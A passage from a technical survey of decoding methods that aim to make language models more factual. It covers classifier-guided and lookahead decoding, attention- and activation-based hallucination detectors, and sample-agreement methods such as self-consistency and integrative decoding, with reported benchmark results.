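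A wrong document causes most of the loss in accuracy even without contrastive decoding. Under greedy decoding, it cut Llama3-8B's accuracy from 91.5% to 4.5%, so contrastive decoding could lower it by at most another 4.5 points. For instance, when a document named Lyon as the capital of France, all four base models answered "Lyon" under greedy decoding, although they answered "Paris" without it.

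The losses in correction are more surprising, because Shi and colleagues designed their method for that case. Even a mild α of 0.25 lowered the correction score of all four base models. One reason is that greedy decoding already followed the document most of the time, so amplification had little to correct. In the example where "two" has a probability of 0.50 and "three" 0.45, amplification helps because the document has only partly shifted the model's prediction. Such cases seem to be rare in this benchmark and much more common in NQ-Swap, where a fixed contrast raised Llama3-8B's score by 30 points in Wang and colleagues' tests.

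Another reason is that the contrast distorts the length and form of answers. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B at τ = 2 gave the right answer, Sudan, but in a long sentence copied from the document, which does not count as an exact match. Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B wrote rows of underscores or scraps of web pages. Some of the measured loss therefore occurs because the answers are less usable, not because they are less faithful to the document. A plausibility constraint might prevent the underscores and scraps, since it excludes improbable tokens like these, but it would do less to prevent copying.

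Adaptive routing recovers part of the lost knowledge, but it was still wrong on two thirds of Llama3-8B's resistance items and more than three quarters for the other three base models. It relies on the model's confidence, which is an unreliable guide to truth. In the World Cup example, the top probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when the model reads the document, so the method gives more weight to memory and answers "two", which is correct only if the document is wrong.

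Leaning toward memory also hurts accuracy when documents are good. On NQ, whose passages are reliable, adaptive routing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%. Results on instruction-tuned models were also mixed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained about 24 points on resistance and lost about 6 on correction. If we ignore the small change on agreement, the method improves this model's overall accuracy when resistance cases are more than about a quarter as common as correction cases. Llama-2-13B-Chat gained 10.5 points on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction, so it improves overall only when resistance cases are more than about 1.7 times as common as correction cases. TriState-Bench contains equal numbers of each, a mixture that a working search system would probably not produce.

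TriState-Bench's resistance items and NQ-Swap give a model almost the same task. A passage contains a false answer to a question, and the model may have learned the true one. NQ-Swap scores the false answer as correct, while TriState-Bench scores it as an error. LLaMA-30B's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap was therefore a gain in faithfulness to the passage, but most of the additional "correct" answers were factually false. Context-aware decoding always strengthens the document's influence, which makes answers more faithful when the model would otherwise neglect the document. It makes them more factual only if the document is a better source than the model's memory, and a user has to establish that before choosing α.

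## Steering generation with classifiers and lookahead

Context-aware decoding and the other contrastive methods choose each token using its probabilities at that step, but a token that looks safe then can still lead to an error. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, where a model summarizing a news article scores "World" above "British" as the next word. Neither word makes a claim by itself, but the summary that continues from "World" makes one that is not in the article.

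A system can catch such errors early by using a classifier to estimate from the unfinished text whether the finished text will be true, or by using lookahead, which means drafting the rest of the text and checking the draft. Wang and colleagues list this kind of guided decoding as one of the three main families of recent methods, along with contrastive decoding and methods that generate several tokens at once.

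### The rule from Bayes' theorem

Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token, and F the event that the finished text is factual. Bayes' theorem gives

P(w | x, F) = P(w | x) · P(F | x, w) / P(F | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the probability of a token, given that the text will be factual, is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that the text will be factual if that token comes next.

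Suppose a model has written "The capital of Washington State is a" and the next token is either "port" or "small". Seattle and Olympia, the actual capital, both have ports, so "port" is not itself an error. But in this invented example, the model usually continues "port" with "city called Seattle" and "small" with "city called Olympia".

| Token | Ordinary probability | Chance of a factual text | Product | Final probability |
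|---|---|---|---|---|
| "port" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| "small" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The products add up to 0.51, the chance that ordinary sampling would produce a factual text. If the model writes "port", the rule applies again at the name of the city, where "Seattle" would get a chance of zero. If the chances were exact, sampling by this rule would never produce an error, and factual texts would stay as likely relative to one another as they were under the original model.

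No one knows the exact chances, and estimating them requires information about which city is the capital. The systems below get such information from a supplied document, labelled answers or a larger model. Those that use a document are designed to keep the output faithful to it.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) turned the rule into a practical method, though for controlling style and topic rather than facts. They labelled finished texts and trained a classifier to predict the label from every beginning of each text. During generation, the classifier scores only the model's 200 most probable tokens. In one test, the task was to complete Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre and rhyme. GPT-2 never succeeded alone and succeeded 44% of the time with the classifier, although an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. To rhyme with "fear", it wrote "That's pretty clear", where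 "pretty" added the syllables needed to put the rhyme in the right place.

### Labels for unfinished text

Suppose a classifier is trained on the beginnings of answers, each labeled by whether the full answer is factual. If an answer goes wrong only in its last sentence, all its correct beginnings are also labeled "false". With enough data, the classifier still learns the right probability that a beginning leads to a false answer, but with little data these labels are noisy. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) therefore label each token separately in *KCTS*, with 1 for tokens before the first unsupported one and 0 from there on.

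They made the training data automatically. In some examples, they replaced the document behind a reply with an unrelated one and labelled every token 0. In others, they cut the reply at a random point and had a model finish it at a temperature above 1, which encourages errors. They labelled only the new ending 0.

A detector trained this way mostly recognises errors that have already happened. It would score "port" and "small" about equally. KCTS compensates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go, which tries out continuations before committing to a token. Each round has four steps:

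1. Starting from the current text, follow the branch with the highest value of V/n + c · P · √N/(1 + n) until reaching an unexplored point. V/n is the branch's average detector score so far, P its probability under the model, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a setting that encourages exploration.
2. Add the model's most probable next tokens as new branches.
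3. Score the text at that point with the detector.
4. Use the score to update the averages of all the branches on the path.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system outputs the next token with the most visits. Each round runs the language model and the detector once, so 50 rounds would take about 50 runs of each for every token.

Choi and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, in conversations where its replies had to follow a supplied passage. A separate model scored groundedness (agreement with the passage) and naturalness. Copying measures how closely the reply matches the passage's wording.

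| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1% |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0% |
| New detector, no search | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6% |
| KCTS | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 95.2 | 76.4 | 37.8% |

Both the new labels and the search improved groundedness, but on news summaries the search did not improve consistency with the article (96.6 without it, 96.0 with it). Fine-tuning on the conversation task produced more grounded and natural responses than KCTS, with less copying, but it can weaken a model's other abilities, which KCTS leaves intact. The comparison has no greedy decoding baseline, so part of the gain over ordinary sampling may come from removing randomness.

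Human raters scored the groundedness of 100 replies at 2.37 out of 3 with KCTS and 1.95 without it. Two of the three raters were authors of the paper.

Guiding only the first five tokens and sampling the rest normally raised groundedness to 85.9, achieving over 60% of the full gain. Early tokens therefore appear to strongly influence whether a reply stays faithful to its source.

### Drafting the rest of the text

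Wan and colleagues avoid judging unfinished text because existing measures of faithfulness work badly on it. For each candidate token, their method greedily completes the whole summary and compares it with the article. The token's score is

score(w) = log P(text up to w) + λ · h(completed summary)

where λ is a weight and h measures how well each word of the summary matches some word in the article. This requires no new classifier. They combined it with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts (here ten) instead of one.

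They used BART-large, a summarisation model with 406 million parameters. Human raters judged 200 summaries from each of two datasets, with these shares free of factual errors:

| Method | XSum | CNN-DM |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 32.0% | 81.5% |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% |

The 13-point gain on XSum is substantial, while CNN-DM left almost no room for improvement. A model can become more faithful just by copying from the source, and the XSum summaries did become about 7% less abstractive, but the share of summaries without errors rose by a relative 30%. Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative.

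Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues then trained a new model on the lookahead summaries. With greedy decoding, this model took 0.49 seconds per summary and kept over half of lookahead's improvement on DAE, an automatic measure of factual errors. For a fixed task, lookahead may therefore be more useful for producing training data than for answering users.

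### A classifier on attention

A model that strays from its document may also pay less attention to it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this idea. (Chuang also led the work on DoLa.) For each attention head, the lookback ratio is

LR = A(document) / (A(document) + A(new text))

where A is the average attention per token. LLaMA 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so every position yields 1,024 ratios. The detector averages them over a stretch of text, and a simple linear classifier turns the averages into a probability that the stretch is faithful. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by marking unsupported passages in the model's own answers.

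The model computes attention before it chooses a token, so all candidates for that token share the same attention pattern. The classifier therefore can't apply the Bayes rule token by token. Instead, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. The model generates eight tokens for every one it keeps, and the classifier can't help if all eight continuations are wrong.

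LLaMA 2 7B Chat summarised 49.0% of XSum articles correctly with greedy decoding and 58.6% when a detector trained on CNN-DM summaries guided its decoding. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, with documents supplied, rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples did about equally well (59.0% and 74.2%), but the detector, which uses attention features, needed only 1,000 labelled summaries.

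### Confidence read from activations

The systems so far check a text against a document. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, address questions without one. Their classifier, ActCab, reads the model's last-layer activations, averaged over an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. (What such readable signals reveal about a model's knowledge is a separate question.)

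To train it, they sampled four answers to each question and labelled them right or wrong. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by predicted confidence and used each group's accuracy as the training target. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.054, from 0.089 for the best earlier method. But a well-calibrated classifier can still guide generation poorly. If it assigned every answer the model's average accuracy, it would have no gap but could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

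CoDec, the decoding method built on ActCab, considers the seven most probable tokens and gives each the score

score(w) = 0.3 · p(w) + 0.7 · c(w)

where p is the token's probability and c the classifier's confidence after reading it. This is a sum, while the Bayes rule requires a product, and the difference can be large. A token with a probability of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.493, slightly more than a token with a probability of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.30, which scores 0.48. The products would be 0.007 and 0.27. CoDec can therefore overrule a model that is confidently wrong, but it relies heavily on the classifier. As a safeguard, it keeps its answer only if ActCab rates the whole answer above the greedy one.

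CoDec changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.2 points compared with greedy decoding on four ordinary question sets and three Llama models, and most of these changes could be due to chance. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it did slightly worse with two of the models. When asked which animals have about 6,200 known species, it replaced "mammals" with "birds", which is also wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models lack the knowledge to answer such questions.

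The clear gains are on TruthfulQA. The table shows results for greedy decoding, then CoDec, with classifiers trained on two kinds of answers. The two experiments also used different prompts.

| Model | Truthful, sampled answers | Informative | Truthful, human-written answers | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.2% → 46.9% | 91.0% → 87.6% | 42.4% → 77.2% | 91.4% → 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.1% → 46.4% | 89.1% → 86.0% | 34.8% → 67.7% | 94.6% → 83.8% |
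| Llama 3 8B | 28.6% → 42.4% | 87.6% → 89.3% | 58.6% → 83.8% | 81.4% → 71.1% |

Training on human-written answers raised truthfulness much more, but lowered the share of informative answers by 10 to 19 percentage points. Vague answers and refusals are rarely false, so a classifier trained to recognise true answers may score them highly.

Vagueness does not explain all of CoDec's gain. For Llama 2 7B, the percentages of truthful and informative answers with CoDec add up to 149.8%, so at least 49.8% of the answers must have been both. With greedy decoding, the share was at most 42.4%. The same calculation shows a gain for Llama 2 13B but not for Llama 3 8B. Some of the gain may still come from wording. CoDec's corrected answer about Einstein's school record begins "There is no evidence that", and a classifier trained on TruthfulQA could learn to favour that phrase whatever follows it.

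CoDec lowered generation speed by about 15%, from 29.1 to 24.8 tokens per second. This is far cheaper than tree search or full lookahead.

### Checking partial answers in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems try to intervene only where an error seems likely. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses a larger model to check the output every few tokens. The check divides each token's probability under the larger model by its probability under the model that generated it. If the weighted average of these ratios is too low, a small tree search replaces the tokens, keeping the candidates with the highest ratios at each step. The paper reports improvements for Llama 2 7B Chat of 15.4% on TruthfulQA, 11.2% on TriviaQA and 13.6% on GSM8K.

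The replacement step uses the original contrastive ratio, which can favour Lyon over Paris as the capital of France. The check reduces this risk because Paris, with a ratio of 0.94 in the earlier example, would normally pass without revision. The factual information comes from the larger model, so the natural baseline is to let that model answer.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They target these entities rather than whole claims because an entity can be checked as soon as it appears, without waiting for the sentence to end. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also targets entities for this reason, but uses a more complex classifier.

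Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names and dates in model answers as genuine or invented. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of the model that wrote the answers. They measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random invented item a higher risk score than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.50. On Llama-3.3-70B, their classifier reached 0.87, or 0.90 with small trainable additions to the model. A version of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples differ in meaning, reached 0.71 and requires far more computation.

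The labels contain many errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If one item in five were invented, only about 56% of the flagged items would be invented.

So far, Obeso and colleagues have used the detector only as a proof of concept, making the model abstain when the risk is high. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains four classifiers, two to find invented names and two to grade the model's corrections and retractions. For models that read images, *HALMES* (2026) intervenes based on a risk score that a small classifier computes from attention. It uses two thresholds so that a brief jump in the score does not trigger an intervention.

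### Detectors on new topics and tasks

A detector can perform almost perfectly on the kind of text it was trained on and little better than chance on other text. Chuang and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to questions and tested them on eight-token stretches of summaries. The AUROC of a classifier that used the model's hidden states fell from 0.97 to 0.58, while that of Lookback Lens fell from 0.87 to 0.66. A developer who tested only on answers to questions would therefore have picked the worse classifier for summaries.

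The failure also affected decoding. When hidden-state classifiers trained on CNN-DM guided the model, 47.5 to 48.9% of its XSum summaries were correct, no better than the 49.0% with greedy decoding.

Lookback Lens also transferred, with some loss, from the 7B model to LLaMA 2 13B Chat after a linear mapping between their attention heads. It improved XSum results by 3.2 points on the 13B model, but gave no significant gain when the task also changed. Obeso and colleagues found that classifiers trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers did not perform as well on long answers as classifiers trained on long answers.

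A detector's accuracy can also depend on position within a text. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, finds that trained detectors fit the early steps of the reasoning and get worse on later ones. On the unfaithful steps, the two trained detectors it names, SAPLMA and HaloScope, had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 25.4 and 14.9. Claude 3.7, used as an outside judge, reached 97.8, but this check requires running a much stronger model.

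### When search finds the detector's mistakes

A search that keeps the highest-scoring text will favour text that the detector overrates. Suppose that true continuations score 0.8, while 1 in 20 false ones scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.2. If 7 of 8 candidates are false, the chance that a false one scores highest is 30%. If 56 of 64 are false, the chance is 94%. The wider search is far more likely to select an error, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases. The same problem affects methods that choose among complete answers.

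Wan and colleagues also found that ranking summaries by a single faithfulness measure often over-fitted that measure and lowered the scores on others, so they ranked by a weighted combination of four. Even then, scores on the chosen measures improved more than human ratings did. On XSum, ranking raised the score on FactCC, one of the four, from 23.0 to 40.1, but the share of summaries that human raters judged error-free rose by only 6 points. Lookahead, which did not use FactCC, left the FactCC score almost unchanged at 23.4 but raised the error-free share by 13 points.

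KCTS shows a milder version of this. Compared with using the same detector without search, it raised the detector's own score from 97.5 to 98.3 and groundedness by 4 points, but lowered the automatic naturalness score by 8. Human raters still found KCTS more fluent than ordinary sampling, so the drop in naturalness may partly be an error in the automatic measure.

None of these experiments gradually widened the search while people checked the facts, so they do not show how wide the search can get before a higher detector score no longer means more accurate text. Using a detector only to stop or abstain, as Obeso and colleagues do, is less likely to favor text that the detector overrates, because the system does not search for high-scoring text.

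## Choosing long answers by agreement among samples

Sampling several answers from the same model and checking where they agree requires no labelled examples, unlike training a detector. The idea comes from tasks with short answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, this majority vote solved 74.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

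The vote helps because many different solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose the most probable solution has a probability of 0.05 and ends in 14, while hundreds of less probable ones end in 18 and have a total probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding may follow the first solution, but the vote will nearly always return 18.

A one-token fact can't be reached by such a variety of routes. In the Washington State example, where "Seattle" has probability 0.50 and "Olympia" has 0.40, a vote over enough samples returns "Seattle", the same answer greedy decoding gives in a single run.

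The method relies on a hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Agreement helped identify correct answers in a way that the probability of a single solution did not. When they also weighted each solution by its length-adjusted probability, accuracy stayed about the same (74.1%) because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions.

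Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of answers because voting works poorly on long answers. Suppose a model can mention ten facts in a biography and includes each independently with a probability of 0.7. Even if it always worded the facts the same way, two samples would contain the same facts only 0.4% of the time, so nearly every sample would get a single vote. Long answers are also usually only partly right, so the answer with the most votes could still contain errors.

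### Letting the model choose

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replace the count with the model's judgement. They sample eight answers, put them all in one prompt, and ask the model to select the most consistent one. In one of their examples, each answer is a list of names and no two lists match, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

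On TruthfulQA, this method raised PaLM 2-L's share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%, and its share of informative answers from 95.1% to 99.0%. At least 66.7% of its answers were therefore both truthful and informative, compared with at most 62.1% under greedy decoding. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of truthful answers rose from 79.8% to 82.5%, a gain of about 22 questions, and the share of informative answers hardly changed.

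The gains do not extend reliably to other models or to longer text. In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Truthfulness rose by 1.7 to 3.4 points on five of them and fell by 4.4 points on Llama 2. On LongFact, a benchmark of answers that often exceed a thousand tokens, the share of true facts fell slightly for all six models.

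Cheng and colleagues noticed that the models tended to choose whichever sample came first in the prompt. Chen and colleagues had shuffled the samples and found that the scores barely changed, but this does not rule out the bias, because a model that always picked the first sample would also score about the same in every order. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2-L did at least score above the 62.9% obtained by choosing samples at random.

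A later method, *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), avoids the long prompt by appending a few trained tokens to each sample and comparing the resulting vectors. Like universal self-consistency, it selects a whole answer, so any errors in that answer remain.

### Ten samples and a threshold

The alternative is to break the answers into claims and count each claim separately. If a model states a claim with probability p in each of n independent samples, the chance that the claim appears in at least m of them is

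P(kept) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. The table shows the results for ten samples and four invented kinds of claim.

| Claim | Probability in one sample | Kept if in at least 5 | Kept if in at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often-stated fact | 0.7 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Random error | 0.2 | 3% | 62% |
| Shared misconception | 0.8 | 99% | over 99.9% |
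| Rarely stated fact | 0.1 | 0.2% | 26% |

Suppose a biography could contain ten often-stated facts, ten rarely stated ones, 20 random errors and one misconception. An average sample then has 12.8 claims, of which 63% are true. Keeping the claims that appear in at least five samples gives 11.2 claims, of which 85% are true. The number of true claims rises from 8.0 to 9.5 because the filter recovers facts that any one sample might leave out.

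But the answer now almost certainly includes the misconception and omits the rarely stated facts. On average, 6.5 of those ten facts appear in at least one of the ten samples. Lowering the threshold to two samples keeps 2.6 of them but also adds 12 random errors, and only 48% of the claims are then true. No threshold can separate a fact that the model states 10% of the time from an error that it states equally often.

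*Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a similar rule on short answers as a baseline. The baseline returns the answer generated at temperature 0 if at least half of the further samples support it, and otherwise abstains.

### Merging the claims that recur

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, apply such a threshold to long answers in four steps:

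1. Sample 50 answers and split them into sentences, or into items if the answer is a list.
2. Group sentences with similar meanings, using vectors from a separate model.
3. Discard every group with fewer members than a set threshold.
4. Give the longest sentence from each remaining group to the language model, which combines them into one answer. For lists, the remaining items are the answer.

The models tested were ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. The table shows ChatGPT's results on QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of correct answers. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the model lists.

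| Method | Items listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One sample, without its uncommon items | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| Most consistent whole sample | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Atomic self-consistency | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Merging items that pass a Wikipedia check | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Compared with the average of five random samples, merging raised recall by nearly seven points but precision by less than two. This comparison does not show how much the method gains over greedy decoding.

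The results also confirm the loss of rare facts. The 50 samples together contained 40.1% of the correct items, but only 20.5% reached the final list. About half of the correct items that the model had produced at least once were therefore missing. (Other correct answers may never appear in any sample.)

Agreement mattered less on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need paragraph-length answers. The share of reference answers that appeared in the text rose from 37.1% for one sample to 44.1% when groups were chosen by agreement. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues merged the same number of randomly chosen groups, the share was 42.6%. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from combining several samples into a longer answer, not from choosing the claims they agreed on. The measure ignores false claims, so it cannot show whether the agreed claims were more accurate.

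The last step can also undo the filtering by adding claims that appear in no sample. The ASQA prompt includes an instruction to add any missing details, and one of its worked examples names an actor, Nathan Purdee, who appears in none of the sentences to be combined.

### Scoring claims by their links

Counting how many samples support each claim produces many ties, especially with few samples. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) proposes breaking these ties by also considering which samples a claim appears in. The method takes one greedy answer and four samples, has the model split them into claims, and removes duplicates. It then builds a graph with a point for each answer and each claim, and a line from each answer to every claim it supports. The number of lines at a claim is the ordinary count.

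They tried several other scores, and the best was closeness centrality. In a connected graph with N points, the closeness of claim v is

C(v) = (N − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where d(v, u) is the smallest number of lines between v and another point u, and the sum covers all the other points.

Suppose four samples describe a scientist. All four give her field, the first three give her birthplace, only the first mentions a prize, and only the fourth mentions a marriage. The field has a closeness of 0.70, the birthplace 0.50, the prize 0.39 and the marriage 0.35. Counting the samples that contain each claim would give the prize and the marriage the same score, but closeness ranks the prize higher because it comes from a sample that shares more claims with the others.

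Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, using Wikipedia to label the claims. Their results support the premise that true claims recur more often. Simple counting separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 on biographies and 0.74 to 0.79 on PopQA, which covers a wider range of subjects.

Closeness raised these figures by 0.02 to 0.06. Closeness with five answers beat counting with ten in all six comparisons, so it could roughly halve the number of samples needed. On Natural Questions, the two scores had almost the same AUROC. Jiang and colleagues report more labelling errors on that dataset, which may have hidden a difference. A newer comparison, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), adds two more centrality measures.

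The method keeps the claims whose scores pass a threshold and has the model join them into an answer. In a test with GPT-3.5 on 180 biographies, factuality was up to 18% higher than with greedy decoding for the same number of claims. At 95% precision, scoring claims by closeness gave 70% more true claims than the best alternative score.

Taking claims from all five answers instead of only the greedy one helped when the output was long, but lowered the highest accuracy the method could reach. A user who wants a few very reliable claims may therefore do better by removing doubtful claims from a greedy answer. Accuracy at strict thresholds may be inflated, because an output with no claims gets a perfect factuality score.

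### Agreement at each token

Integrative decoding, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, avoids splitting answers into claims. It first samples several answers. For each one, it builds an input with the question, that answer and the question again, and the model processes all these inputs in parallel. The next token is the one with the highest value of

score(w) = Σ log p(w | question, sample j, question, text so far)

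where the sum runs over the samples. Every copy then receives the chosen token, so all of them write the same final answer.

Suppose two samples name Olympia as the capital of Washington and one names Seattle. With an Olympia sample in the input, the model gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.80 and "Seattle" 0.15. With the Seattle sample, it gives them 0.25 and 0.70. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so "Olympia" gets 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.16 and "Seattle" gets 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.016.

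One input can outweigh the majority if it makes the model confident enough, even though Cheng and colleagues describe the inputs as voting. If the probability of "Olympia" given the Seattle sample were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the product for "Olympia" would be 0.006, and "Seattle" would have the larger product.

These are their results for greedy decoding, then for integrative decoding with up to 16 samples. The biographies task asks for five achievements of a computer scientist. LongFact recall is the number of true facts divided by 128.

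| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | Biographies, accuracy | LongFact, precision | LongFact, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% | 75.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% | 70.7% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% | 61.1% → 68.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% | 57.1% → 64.2% |
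| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% | 58.3% → 69.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% | 62.7% → 66.4% |

Integrative decoding raised all 24 scores, and the gains did not come from leaving out facts. The number of true facts in Gemma 2's long answers rose from about 75 to about 89. A baseline that put all the samples in one prompt and asked for a corrected answer instead lowered GLM-4's recall from 62.7% to 36.8%. In further tests on biographies, which included Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the gains from integrative decoding tended to grow with model size.

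Different prompts may explain part of the gain. On the biographies, the integrative decoding prompt included a warning that the earlier answer might contain errors and an instruction to extract the correct information, but the greedy prompt had no such warning. The warning cannot explain the whole gain, because accuracy generally kept rising as the number of samples grew from 1 to 16. In a human evaluation with Llama 3, which had no greedy baseline, integrative decoding beat the corrected-answer baseline by only two of 128 questions.

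Agreement may also favour vague claims. If three samples give a birth year of 1941, 1943 and 1946, they disagree on the year but all support "born in the 1940s". In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model using greedy decoding falsely credited the computer scientist David Parnas with developing "slicing", a technique for analysing programs. With integrative decoding, it instead wrote that he was instrumental in advancing software architecture theory. The second claim counts as correct but is much less specific. Measures that count true claims therefore can't show whether a model has become more knowledgeable or just less detailed.

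### Errors that recur

Misconceptions, a special case in the ten-sample example, may make up a growing share of errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors where a model gives the same wrong answer across samples. As models grew, these self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased, while inconsistent errors became much less frequent. All four types of detector in the study had great difficulty detecting self-consistent errors.

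The gains on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions, are consistent with this. A model may repeat a misconception in only a minority of its samples, and agreement can then remove it. Even with integrative decoding, 37% of Llama 3's answers were untruthful, and some of these were probably errors on which the samples agreed.

The biographies show more directly that greater agreement doesn't always bring a proportionate gain in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues scored how well each output agreed with eight samples, from 0 for contradiction to 1 for support. Compared with an ordinary sample, integrative decoding raised agreement by 0.05 for Llama 3 and 0.09 for GLM-4. But Llama 3's accuracy rose by 15.4 points over greedy decoding, while GLM-4's rose by only 7.5. For Llama 2, agreement rose by 0.04 and accuracy by 1.1 points. The claims that samples agreed on were evidently true more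 often for some models than for others.

The example also assumes that each error has the same probability on every question. Suppose instead that a model makes a certain error in every sample on one question in five, and never on the others. The average rate is still 0.2, but the error passes the threshold 20% of the time instead of 3%. On such questions, ten samples are no more informative than one. The same happens if the temperature is so low that the samples are nearly identical.

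Errors within a sample can also depend on one another. If each sample has a 50% chance of confusing a scientist with someone of the same name, the other person's birthplace, employer and prizes all appear in the same samples. These false claims pass or fail a threshold of five in ten samples together, and they have a 62% chance of passing. Closeness between samples might not help here, because the samples that contain these claims resemble one another.

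Matching claims across samples is also hard. Suppose a fact appears in seven samples, worded one way in four and another way in three. If the system treats the two wordings as different claims, neither reaches a threshold of five. *DECK* (2026), which classifies errors by consistency and confidence, describes this matching as an open problem for long answers. It suggests scoring each claim separately, because one biography can contain both an "entrenched" misconception and made-up dates, but it tests only short answers.

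A second model could expose some of the errors that one model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* finds that these errors often differ between models, and its detector improved substantially when it also used another model's internal states, which more samples from the first model would not provide.

### Gains and the number of generations

All these methods generate several answers to produce one. Cheng and colleagues measured the time per token on Llama 3 with four samples. Universal self-consistency took 9.1 times as long as greedy decoding and integrative decoding 11.0 times. A method that compares every fact with every other sample took 82 times as long. Llama 3's ten-point gain on TruthfulQA may justify such a cost, but Llama 2's gain of 1.1 points on biographies probably would not. (These gains come from the number of samples that worked best on validation data, which was not necessarily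 four.)

Atomic self-consistency generates 50 answers, although its gains levelled off after about 20 answers. It then needs only one more model call to combine the sentences. The graph method generates fewer answers but has to check every claim against every answer. Jiang and colleagues obtained more than 20 claims per subject, so using five answers requires more than 100 checks per subject.

Sampled answers to the same prompt repeat much of their computation. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reuses it, which made generation up to three times as fast without making hallucination detection worse. Even at that speed, ten samples would take more than three times as long to generate as one greedy answer, not counting any checking or merging.

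## Whether the gains hold on other models

Most results so far come from a method's own developers, who usually tested it on a few models with settings they chose themselves. Independent tests exist mainly for DoLa and ordinary contrastive decoding, and their results are mostly disappointing. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families, and Sun compared 15 methods on newer, mostly instruction-tuned models. Both studies also show that the way researchers score a test can create gains as large as many published gains.

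### DoLa on ten models

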